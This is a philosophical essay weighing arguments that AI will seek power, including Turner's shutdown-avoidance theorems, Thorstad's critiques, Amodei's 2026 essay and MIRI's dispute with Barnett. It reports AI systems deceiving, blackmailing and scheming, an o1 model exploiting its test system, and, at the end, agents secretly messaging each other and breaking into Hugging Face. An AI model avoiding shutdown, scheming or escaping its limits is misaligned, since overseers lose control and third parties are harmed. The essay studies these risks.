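Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. We subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for *s*, because the agent can't change where it already is. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

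Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places, where it can stay in either for as long as it likes. Shutdown and the two places each have a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent shuts down, its reward averages 1/2. In the room it can choose the better place, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the room gives it more power.

The theorems also compare how often each choice is best. If the three resting places (shutdown and the two places in the room) have the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should therefore avoid shutdown in the other four. If the room had a thousand places, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

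Turner and his colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the options one action leaves open include a copy of everything another action leaves open. Then, under certain conditions, if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the action with more options will be the better choice at least as often as the other. In their Pac-Man example, moving left means immediate death. If we keep the maze and the ghosts but change what the player is rewarded for, staying alive is still the better choice under most reward functions.

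This result answers the charge of projection, because an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without anything like a human urge to survive. But Turner and colleagues wrote that they had not proved superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems concern optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, and real AI systems rarely behave optimally. They only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also found a small environment in which the move that gains more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

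David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the theorems fall far short of establishing the danger. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he pointed out that people use "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals, and a stronger one is that most intelligent agents will pursue some power. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which he called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

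He tested the theorems with a thought experiment in which he replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two places left, a Dreamland state will have the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve. By the reasoning that made the agent avoid shutdown, it should now enter Dreamland and stay there. A defender could say that a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, but then we can't infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states. If the agent would enter Dreamland, developers could easily make it harmless by giving it one.

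The theorems also leave out the people who design the system. Most ways of shuffling a good person's values would favour doing something other than helping an old lady, but this doesn't make a good person likely to mug her. Garfinkel made the same objection with his example of aeroplane windows. Turner and his colleagues had partly anticipated it. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

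An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) describes when an AI would strip a region of the universe for resources. Let *c* be the most the AI could lose, by its own values, from changes in the region where humans live. If it can gain more than *c* by using our resources elsewhere, its best plan is to take them. This is true, but as Thorstad observed, the theorem doesn't show that *c* will be small. His example of a small *c* is coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. If developers made the AI care a great deal about humans, then by the same mathematics its best plan might be to bring resources into our region from elsewhere.

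Turner later became one of the harshest critics of this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He now thought he had wrongly assumed that training teaches a system to seek reward. In practice, developers use reward to control how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and a network trained this way need not seek reward. In a footnote, he called the counting arguments in two of his own papers irrelevant.

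In 2024 Turner mainly criticized a newer argument of the same form, about "schemers", AI systems that fake good goals in the way Grace had described. It claimed that training will probably produce a schemer, because many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while an honest AI needs fairly specific ones. Turner borrowed a reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Almost all the functions that fit a set of four-digit addition examples give wrong answers on other sums. Counting those functions would lead us to expect a network trained on the examples to fail on new sums, but trained networks get them right.

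Turner writes on his personal website, turntrout, that the second of his two papers has a chance of applying to realistic agents, but he considers the first paper's focus on optimal policies misleading. He still worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects, and about competition pushing companies to automate decisions. He also said that his criticism did not cover training meant to make an AI agentic. When a commenter asked about very long training on real outcomes, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea. Companies now train AI agents in much this way, so his 2024 criticism is less reassuring about current systems than it may appear.

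### Amodei's milder version

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, proposed a repair in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejected the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seize control. But he also thought it was a mistake to assume that AI would never do anything dangerous unprompted, because AI systems had already shown deception, blackmail and scheming. His argument doesn't depend on a theorem or a chain of probabilities.

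In the usual argument, as Amodei described it, an AI learns to perform many different tasks. Because power helps with all of them, the AI learns to seek power as a general habit and carries that habit into the real world. He called this a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" and complained that people had mistaken it for proof. Whether that is fair to Yudkowsky is disputed. In Amodei's view, the argument assumes, without saying so, that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers had found instead that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these characters rather than creating a new goal.

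Amodei offered what he called a "more moderate and more robust version" of the argument. He said that AI systems develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as AI takes on longer tasks, and some will be destructive. Once AI is capable enough, a behaviour that is coherent, persistent and destructive could threaten everyone. An AI might have absorbed too many stories about machines rebelling. It might decide that humans deserve to die for the way they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game and has to eliminate the other players. Amodei didn't think any one of these was likely. He argued only that the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control is dangerous and could plausibly arise.

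In his argument, AI can become dangerous without a sudden jump in ability. He described progress as smooth but very fast, and imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with fifty million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and ten times as fast as humans. He thought that if such a country chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.

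The argument is hard to refute because most of Amodei's examples would be unaffected even if researchers showed that AI has no general tendency to seek power. But he claims only that "some fraction" of behaviours will be coherent and some fraction destructive, which is compatible with almost any level of risk. If one strange behaviour in a thousand is coherent enough to matter, and one in a thousand of those is destructive, only one in a million is dangerous. That might still be too many, since companies run millions of copies of a model and a fault could affect all of them at once. Amodei called the probability "measurable", but the argument doesn't measure it. He also has a commercial interest in concluding that the danger is serious but manageable.

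His version comes close to replacing the original argument. He kept the claims that people may fail to control what an AI wants and that such an AI could overpower them, but he no longer needed instrumental convergence. An AI that exterminates people because it thinks it is winning a game isn't using power as a means to some further goal. If only this version succeeds, Omohundro's drives will be one of several possible routes to catastrophe.

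| Original premise | Carlsmith | Turner and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Dropped as a requirement, though a fast rise would add to the danger | Dropped | Dropped; progress is smooth but very fast |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Changed: many systems may disempower humanity between them | Dropped | Changed: the advantage comes from millions of fast copies |
| Goal-directedness | Changed: systems plan, but need not maximise a utility function | Kept in a strong form: the agent is optimal | Changed: some odd behaviours become coherent and persistent |
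| Orthogonality | Kept as a claim about what is possible | Kept: the agent may have any reward function | Kept in effect: a brilliant AI may have strange or destructive motives |
| Misalignment | Changed: uncertain, with 40% for the key step | Dropped: the theorems don't predict which rewards designers will choose | Changed: a real risk, but not probable from first principles |
| Instrumental convergence | Kept, with its effects estimated | Changed: now a theorem about keeping options open | Dropped as a requirement |
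| Conclusion | About 5% by 2070, later above 10% | Many environments favour power-seeking for most reward functions; no proof of catastrophe | A serious risk with no figure, and good odds if people act |

### Why the conclusions got weaker

None of these repairs supports the near-certainty that Garfinkel attributed to Yudkowsky. Much of that certainty came from assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Anyone who drops that assumption has to ask how likely people are to fail when they have time to correct their mistakes.

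Suppose we put the jump back into Carlsmith's calculation and assume it would leave people helpless, so that misaligned systems were certain to cause enormous damage and then disempower everyone. Steps 4 and 5 would rise to 100%, and the overall probability would go from 5% to about 20%. A jump might also make alignment harder by ruling out trial and error, which would raise the probability further. But to get close to certainty, someone would have to be nearly sure of every step. Even an overall probability of 90% requires the six steps to average more than 98%.

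The prediction of extinction by Bensinger and colleagues can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because theirs assumes that somebody builds superintelligent AI, while his includes the chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070. If we assume that the systems are possible and that people have strong incentives to build them, his 2021 figures give about 10%. Even after AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, his figures would give only a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction. An APS system might fall well short of superintelligence, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

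A 5% chance of losing the future is a strong reason to act, just as the divers' one in twenty was a strong reason to close the bridge. But it may justify different actions than near certainty would. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction has little reason to accept anything short of a halt. Amodei favoured limited rules for now, with stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger grew, and he thought calls for extreme measures had already produced a backlash.

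A reader could therefore accept Carlsmith's whole argument and conclude that Yudkowsky was far too confident. Yudkowsky could accept most of the same premises and think the 5% estimate came from splitting the problem into too many steps. Showing that the milder argument succeeds wouldn't settle which of them is right. Estimates from repaired arguments also don't always fall over time, since Carlsmith at least doubled his in just over a year.

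### From slight misalignment to catastrophe

The most recent philosophical attack on these arguments, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), concerns how misaligned an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad examines the informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that people will soon deploy many misaligned systems and that misaligned systems would pursue power to a catastrophic extent. He replies that "misaligned" is far too broad, since an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly threatens civilisation. To cause a catastrophe, an AI must give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or want something else so badly that it outweighs any harm to them.

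Thorstad accepted that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But the agent was very simple, and Thorstad thought a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge would be much less likely to make this kind of mistake. He tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with this one aim, and asked whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

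This is good evidence that language models understand what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what they would do, since an AI can describe the right action without being disposed to take it. Carlsmith had similarly argued that an AI built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win just because it became more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good". Thorstad can answer that language models learn from human writing and don't start with a goal like that. But some of the behaviour that Amodei listed, such as blackmail, came from systems that could presumably have explained what was wrong with it. The known cases so far show bad behaviour, but it falls well short of what catastrophe requires.

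Carlsmith's defenders can also reply that Thorstad asks for more than the argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue disastrous amounts of power. Carlsmith needed only some deployed systems to seek power, and he added up their effects. A thousand systems could each take a modest amount of control that nobody managed to win back, even if none of them aimed to rule the world.

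This reply preserves the structure of Carlsmith's argument but doesn't justify his probabilities. Someone who finds Thorstad persuasive might halve the probabilities for steps 3 and 4, which would bring the total down from 5% to about 1.3%. That is still within the range Carlsmith considered, and many people would think a risk of that size worth a great deal of effort to avoid. To show that the risk is negligible, a critic needs to find gaps in the argument that these systems are dangerous and also give a positive reason to expect them to be safe.

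The last step can also be challenged. Carlsmith gave it a 95% probability but admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Thorstad discusses, distinguishes three things "disempowerment" might mean: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people lose influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales argues that many forms of disempowerment would not be existentially catastrophic. If he is right, a future could satisfy Carlsmith's fifth step and still turn out tolerably well.

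Philosophers also disagree about whether extremely powerful AI would come into conflict with people at all. Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that disaster happens only if every defence fails. Rory Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, objects that they never support their claim that such systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Thorstad finds much the same step missing from the argument about misalignment.

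Agreement on the repairs is therefore limited. Thorstad acknowledges that prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried, and that many researchers express sympathy for their concerns in surveys, but he still thinks the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail. Turner thinks many of the technical arguments are worthless, but he worries about AI agents anyway. Carlsmith and Amodei think the danger is real, but they don't think anyone has shown that doom is likely. Much of the disagreement is about how much an argument has to establish before people should act on it. Thorstad holds that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim and needs a correspondingly strong argument. Amodei thinks it is enough to show that the dangerous combination is plausible, which is much easier to do but supports a much weaker conclusion.

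## Did critics repair the argument or misread it?

Amodei presented his version as a correction to an argument that assumed too much. Yudkowsky answered that the argument had never made those assumptions. He and his colleagues at MIRI had given a similar answer in 2023, when Matthew Barnett suggested that language models had made one of their old problems easier. If they are right, the supposed repairs restate the original argument, and they deserve the credit for whatever survives. Otherwise, they are claiming credit for a better argument than the one they published.

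The bridge inspector could likewise say, after the divers' survey, that by "cables" she had always meant whatever held up the deck. She might sincerely remember it that way, because she now knows which part failed. Her notice and field notes are better evidence of what she meant, since she wrote them before she knew.

### What Barnett claimed about GPT-4

Barnett, who later co-wrote the complaint that the AI safety community has no standard argument, was writing in 2023, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. His subject was what MIRI called the value identification problem. Solving it means producing a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good that outcome is by human standards. In theory, a developer could then attach the function to a machine that searches for the actions whose outcomes score highest.

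This is different from getting an AI to understand what people value, because an AI might understand and then lie or stay silent, leaving its makers with nothing they could use. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 does share what it knows. When asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it usually answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person would. It also tends to do what its users mean when following their words literally would produce an absurd result. He expected later models to be able to serve as an adequate "human value function". He concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI expected, so its researchers should think alignment somewhat easier too.

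He thought an AI can fail to do what people want either because people specified their wishes badly or because the AI doesn't aim to carry them out. He thought MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 was evidence about the first. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human welfare. He also denied claiming that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, and warned readers at the top of his post against that reading.

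### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of, and that anyone whose close reading of his old essays suggested otherwise should "back up and start over". Barnett protested that he had not attributed that view to him. Yudkowsky also explained that he thought the complexity of human values mattered because the more complicated the thing developers need to put into an AI's preferences, the more ways they have to get it slightly wrong. In his view, putting the same thing into the AI's predictions does not help with that problem.

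Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, argued that preferences are harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. A fault in reasoning that ruins its chemistry will probably ruin its economics as well, so training it to be capable tends to correct the fault. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can be just as good at chemistry. One critic answered that developers can make reality bite back for values too, by including moral behaviour in the training and penalising lapses. Bensinger then imagined an AI that is trained to want diamonds but actually wants to calculate digits of pi, and has worked out that producing diamonds is the best way to achieve that. It will score as well as an AI that really wants diamonds, so training on those scores can't distinguish the two.

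Soares came closest to identifying where he and Barnett disagreed. He doubted that good answers to everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, could give us a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit. He thought careful people might specify such a goal indirectly, by directing the machine to work out what humanity would want on reflection. He estimated that choosing a worthwhile goal was less than 20% of the whole problem, and that most of the rest was being able to make an AI pursue any chosen goal at all.

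Another commenter proposed a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this summary, human values are a small target because they are complex, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. But a very short message can now pick out the target, since a programmer can write a line of code that asks GPT what is good. A defender of MIRI replied that a line of code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. Even so, the model's answers help only if the AI acts on them, and Barnett had not claimed to know how to ensure that.

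The two sides may be closer than they sounded. Suppose that in 2015 someone thought people had a 50% chance of learning to specify values in time and, if they did, a 10% chance of making an AI care about those values. The overall chance of success would be 5%. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance rises to 9%. Barnett could say that the chance of success has nearly doubled, and Yudkowsky could say that failure is still the likely outcome.

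### Four tests

An author who says "that is what I always meant" is giving testimony about a text after learning which of its premises failed. A critic also knows which premise failed, and may find it in old essays where a reader at the time would not have. To reduce the effects of hindsight, we can look for evidence that dates from before the dispute:

1. *Wording.* What did the authors actually write before the new evidence arrived?
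2. *Removal.* If we delete the disputed premise, does the rest of the argument still support the conclusion as strongly?
3. *Readers.* How did informed people understand the argument at the time?
4. *Research.* What work did the authors do because they believed it?

The removal test identifies essential premises, but it can't show what an author believed, so it isn't enough on its own. The inspector's notice might have justified closing the bridge even without the paragraph on corrosion, and corrosion could still have been her real reason. If the test were enough, a defender could discard any premise that failed and say that the author had never relied on it.

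What an author emphasises is also a poor guide to his main idea. In one published dialogue, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise him as having a particular "MAIN idea", because what he stressed depended on what the other person found hard to accept. Soares likewise said he had usually begun by explaining that values are fragile, because most audiences needed to hear that first. These explanations are reasonable but also convenient, because an author who doesn't identify his main idea never has to admit that it was wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar complaint in the title of their 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

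### Two essays about genies

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that alters probabilities to bring about whatever its owner specifies. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask the device to move her further from the building's centre. It may fling her out, because you forgot to say you wanted her alive and unhurt. You can add those conditions, but you will have left out others. A safe wish would have to contain all the judgements you would make about the possible outcomes, which is a large but finite amount of information.

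In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand human values. If that had been his point, he wrote, he would have used an AI as his main example. The copy on Read the Sequences opens without the note, so readers there see the essay much as its first readers did. The original wording supports him, because the Outcome Pump has no mind and so can't misunderstand anybody. The whole difficulty is in specifying the wish, which is the difficulty that Barnett said GPT-4 had reduced. The note therefore rebuts a misreading that Barnett disowned, but doesn't answer Barnett's own claim.

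Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013) answered people who thought that a superintelligent machine would obviously know what its makers meant. He replied that this knowledge would come too late, because the programmers have to write the machine's goals before it is clever, and their imperfect understanding goes on driving it "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". Anyone who had read this should have understood that MIRI did not expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

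Barnett also noticed that the genie in Bensinger's 2013 essay pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, but doesn't care what they had intended. In 2023 Bensinger and Soares were more worried that developers couldn't give an AI any goal of their choosing. "It knows but doesn't care" describes both failures, but better specification would help with only the first. Someone who uses the 2013 essay to show that MIRI had always meant the second is therefore keeping the essay's slogan but changing its argument. The tank and smiley-face examples in Yudkowsky's 2006 draft are better evidence that he had the second failure in mind.

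Other early texts contain evidence for both sides. In a 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, his term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, Yudkowsky wrote that saying what we want "isn't the hardest part of the problem". But in 2008 he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying a category such as "good" that no set of training examples could fully define. A 2016 paper by Soares supports both readings. He warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, and also that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

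A year later Soares gave a talk based on the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first fault he identified was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine properly to the result. These are almost exactly the two problems Barnett said MIRI had believed in.

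Yudkowsky insisted that MIRI had always been talking about getting things into an AI's preferences. That is consistent with these texts, because specifying a goal is part of giving an AI the right preferences. But it treats choosing the right goal and making the AI adopt it as one problem, and Barnett's argument depended on separating them.

### What survives if specification is easy

The core of MIRI's argument doesn't depend on specification being hard, because an AI that gives excellent answers about right and wrong might still pursue other goals. The argument does lose some support, however. A reader in 2008 had two obstacles to worry about, and removing most of one should probably make that reader less confident of catastrophe.

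Yudkowsky and Soares also still rely on complexity. On their book's website, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* discusses evidence that adjusting a language model to behave well in one respect can make it behave well in many others. They accept this as a sign that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. But they doubt that a superintelligence should pursue whatever the model has learned to treat as goodness, because human value is complicated and many things resemble it most of the time. In the story of the burning building, complexity makes a wish hard to write down, whereas here it makes a learned approximation dangerous to maximise, even if the approximation looks good in ordinary cases. Soares told Barnett something similar, and recalled that Yudkowsky had long said the difficulty begins where people can no longer judge the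 results.

Early readers disagreed about what the argument meant. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion from around 2015, one participant explained Yudkowsky's view by imagining an AI with the goal of making humans happy. It would understand that its programmers hadn't wanted it to put everyone on a dopamine drip, but "it just won't care". MIRI defends the same reading, which this participant gave years before GPT-4. A critic in the same long-running debate thought all of Yudkowsky's disasters required an AI that couldn't use ordinary context when it judged its plans.

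Rational Animations, a group sympathetic to Yudkowsky, adapted the essay as an animated video, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), and he approved their small changes to his text. They summarise it as showing why specifying our values to a powerful optimiser is far harder than it seems, and add that humanity has no idea how to make AIs follow complex goals that track those values. Sympathetic readers therefore took away both difficulties. The video appeared after GPT-4, so it is weaker evidence of how people first understood the argument than the 2015 discussion is, but its makers had no wish to embarrass Yudkowsky.

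The claim that Barnett disowned keeps recurring in a stronger form. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) says that much, if not all, of the older thinking on AI risk relied on the premise that nobody could convey human values to a computer. That is too sweeping. In the 2017 version of its technical agenda, MIRI compared learning human intentions to learning to recognise cats in pictures, where direct programming is hopeless but training works. It also said that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would not necessarily pursue them.

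MIRI's choice of research supports the same conclusion. Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had worked on making advanced AI analysable and understandable, not on language processing or machine ethics. If MIRI had thought AI systems would be dangerous because they couldn't understand English or morality, it would surely have spent more time on both. But MIRI did study value learning, as Soares's paper shows, and it would have had little reason to if specifying values had seemed easy.

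MIRI's researchers did misjudge timing. Yudkowsky once praised another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger agreed that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language before it could match humans in general scientific ability, and said that they had revised some of their models of AI. He denied that this early command of language made alignment easier, but it gives researchers years to study systems that can discuss human values and can't yet overpower anyone. Yudkowsky's statement that he always expected superintelligence to understand people doesn't address this, because GPT-4 was nowhere near superintelligence.

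On these tests, Barnett did not misread MIRI. The dated texts support MIRI's insistence that making an AI care was the harder problem, but MIRI had also told readers that specifying values would be hard. A version of the argument that depends only on the difficulty of making an AI care is narrower than the one MIRI published. Because it adds no new premise, it is closer to a reconstruction with a part removed than to a new argument. But readers who had been persuaded by the claim that specifying values would be hard are entitled to lower their estimates.

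### One goal or a hundred

Amodei accuses pessimists of assuming that an AI will focus "monomaniacally" on one narrow goal and pursue it with perfect consistency. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with one goal was just easier to explain. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything", he wrote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the reply in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and called Amodei's description a clear straw man.

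We can check Yudkowsky's reasoning with a small calculation. Suppose an AI divides its matter *R* among *n* things it wants, giving *r*₁ to the first, *r*₂ to the second and so on. It tries to make this total as large as possible:

*U* = *w*₁*f*₁(*r*₁) + *w*₂*f*₂(*r*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*r*ₙ).

Each *f* is the amount of satisfaction the matter produces, and each *w* is how much that satisfaction counts. Suppose first that satisfaction is proportional to the matter used. The AI gets 5 points for each paperclip and 10 for each living person, but a person takes up as much matter as a thousand paperclips, which would be worth 5,000 points. The AI therefore makes only paperclips, even though it values a person twice as much as a paperclip.

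Now suppose that the AI's satisfaction from each want levels off. After enough paperclips it turns to staples, and after enough staples to giant clocks. Most of the matter goes to whichever want levels off most slowly. The AI wants many things, but humans still get nothing unless they are on its list of wants and rank high enough to justify the resources they would use. Yudkowsky said that his argument needs to assume only one thing about the list, that it doesn't include a universe full of conscious beings who enjoy life and care about each other.

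That assumption is about probability, and here the number of wants could matter. Suppose an AI has a hundred independent wants. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of including human welfare, the chance that at least one does is about one in ten million. If each has a 1% chance, the figure is 63%. Yudkowsky compared the hundred wants to a hundred monkeys typing at random, who are practically no more likely than one monkey to produce Shakespeare. He gave a similar answer to people who hoped that training on human writing would help. Monkeys that typed common English letter patterns would do vastly better than random ones, but their chances would still be effectively zero. The comparison illustrates his view that the chance per want is tiny, but doesn't show that it is. Anthropic's findings about humanlike characters in its models give Amodei some reason to think the chance is much larger.

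Even a weak preference for human survival might be enough to save people, because keeping them alive would take so little of a superintelligence's energy. Yudkowsky himself calculated how little in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, and human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, a small fraction of that sunlight. He argued that a superintelligence would not give up even Earth's share of the light unless it wanted to, just as a man with $170 billion will not hand a stranger $77. He is right that people would not be safe merely because keeping them alive takes little energy. But if one weak preference for their survival would be enough, it matters a good deal whether an AI has one want or thousands.

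### Coherence is the real disagreement

Yudkowsky's reply deals with the first half of Amodei's sentence but not the second, which was about how an AI pursues whatever it wants. The formula for *U* already describes an AI that adds all its wants into a single score and chooses every action to raise it. As a commenter who defended Amodei pointed out, a system with a hundred wants could instead act mostly from habit, or pursue different wants in different situations and forget them in between. An AI that maximises a complicated score may still behave like a single-minded fanatic, so the dispute is over whether AIs will pursue their wants coherently. The commenter thought Amodei's one real mistake was to call coherent pursuit a "hidden assumption", because Yudkowsky's side had argued for it openly. He agreed that current language models don't behave this way, but expected future AIs to, because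 pursuing results is effective.

Mowshowitz tried to do without the assumption of coherence. He argued that an AI guided by virtues or rules might also conclude that it should become more powerful. But an AI could have a reason to want some power without having a reason to take over. He also predicted that a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over" its psychological complexity and in effect act optimally, which brings the assumption of coherence back into the argument.

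On the number of goals, the tests favour Yudkowsky. He didn't invent his answer for Amodei, because his 2024 essay, written more than a year before Amodei's, already described AIs with "wacky uncontrolled utility functions with a hundred pieces". He expected at least one piece to be one the AI could always satisfy a little better by using more energy. The essay is still late evidence about an argument from the 2000s, but Omohundro's 2008 version was about utility functions, which can include any number of wants. The original argument therefore doesn't need the assumption of a single goal, and anyone who took the paperclips to be essential mistook an example for a premise.

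Coherence does not pass the removal test. Without it, we can't infer that an AI will use every available resource to get what it wants, and the original argument depends on that inference. Even a sympathetic reader could be unsure why Yudkowsky believed it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* points out that an agent can avoid losing money in circles without having preferences about the whole world, as long as it refuses any trade that would complete a losing circle with its earlier ones. The paper then includes an imagined reply in which Yudkowsky says that he never cared about the literal theorem, that it is unfortunate so many of his followers thought he did, and that he just expected agents with preferences about the world to be easier to train and more competent. The published case was not clear if a follower had to invent this reply.

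MIRI's research doesn't settle what its researchers expected real AIs to be like. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, very unlike anything a safety-minded designer would build from scratch. A person can hold that view and still study idealised agents, either as a safer design or as a picture of what messy systems will eventually become. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a value function attached to a process that maximises it, which shows how far the idealised picture shaped the group's thinking.

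In 2024, Yudkowsky did give reasons to expect coherence. OpenAI had set its o1 model a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found another fault in the test system, started the target itself and had it output the answer. Yudkowsky argued that training AI to solve harder problems teaches it to keep looking for other solutions when one fails, and that companies will keep building such systems because lazy ones earn less. He added that a lazy AI might decide that building a tireless one was the least work. The o1 example shows persistence at a task people had set, which is much weaker than wanting all the Sun's light, but he did identify a process that could make AI more single-minded.

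These reasons differ from Omohundro's, which came from the theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky is right that coherence was a conclusion he had argued for, and Amodei was wrong to call it hidden. But the early theorems don't support that argument. Readers who find the 2024 reasons more convincing are accepting a repair that Yudkowsky himself made.

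## Does evidence from AI systems support the original argument or only the repair?

People now cite many observations of real AI systems in Yudkowsky's favour, including the o1 hacking exercise. An observation can support the original argument either by supporting a premise that the argument shares with the repair, or by confirming something that the argument predicted and rival views did not.

Suppose the deck of the inspector's bridge sags another inch. That supports her over anyone who thinks the bridge is sound, because she said the deck had lost its support. But the divers said this too, so the sag doesn't favour her explanation (corroded cables) over theirs (missing gravel).

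Suppose a reader gives the original AI argument a 20% chance of being right, a repaired version 30% and the sceptics 50%. The reader then sees an AI misbehave in a way that was 60% likely if either argument is right but only 20% likely if the sceptics are. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching likelihood, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives 30% for the original, 45% for the repair and 25% for the sceptics. The original is now more likely to be right, but so is the repair, and the odds between them are still two to three. Only an observation that was more likely under the original than under the repair would shift those odds in the original's favour.

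The table lists some observations that could distinguish between the views. The second column follows the early texts, and the third mostly follows Carlsmith. The last follows *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, in which Barnett and colleagues replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The entries are approximate because none of these writers made such a table.

| Observation | Original argument | Repaired argument | Sceptical view |
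|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system suddenly far outstrips all others | Expected | Possible, but not needed | Not expected |
| Weaker systems misbehave openly before stronger ones exist | Little useful warning expected | Expected | Expected, and a chance to fix the fault |
| Capable agents gather access and resources that nobody gave them | Expected of almost all advanced systems | Expected of some | Rare |
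| AI failures resemble human faults | Not predicted | Expected on Amodei's version | Expected |
| Each generation of AI is easier to control than the last | Weak evidence of safety | Lowers the risk | Expected |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

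OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

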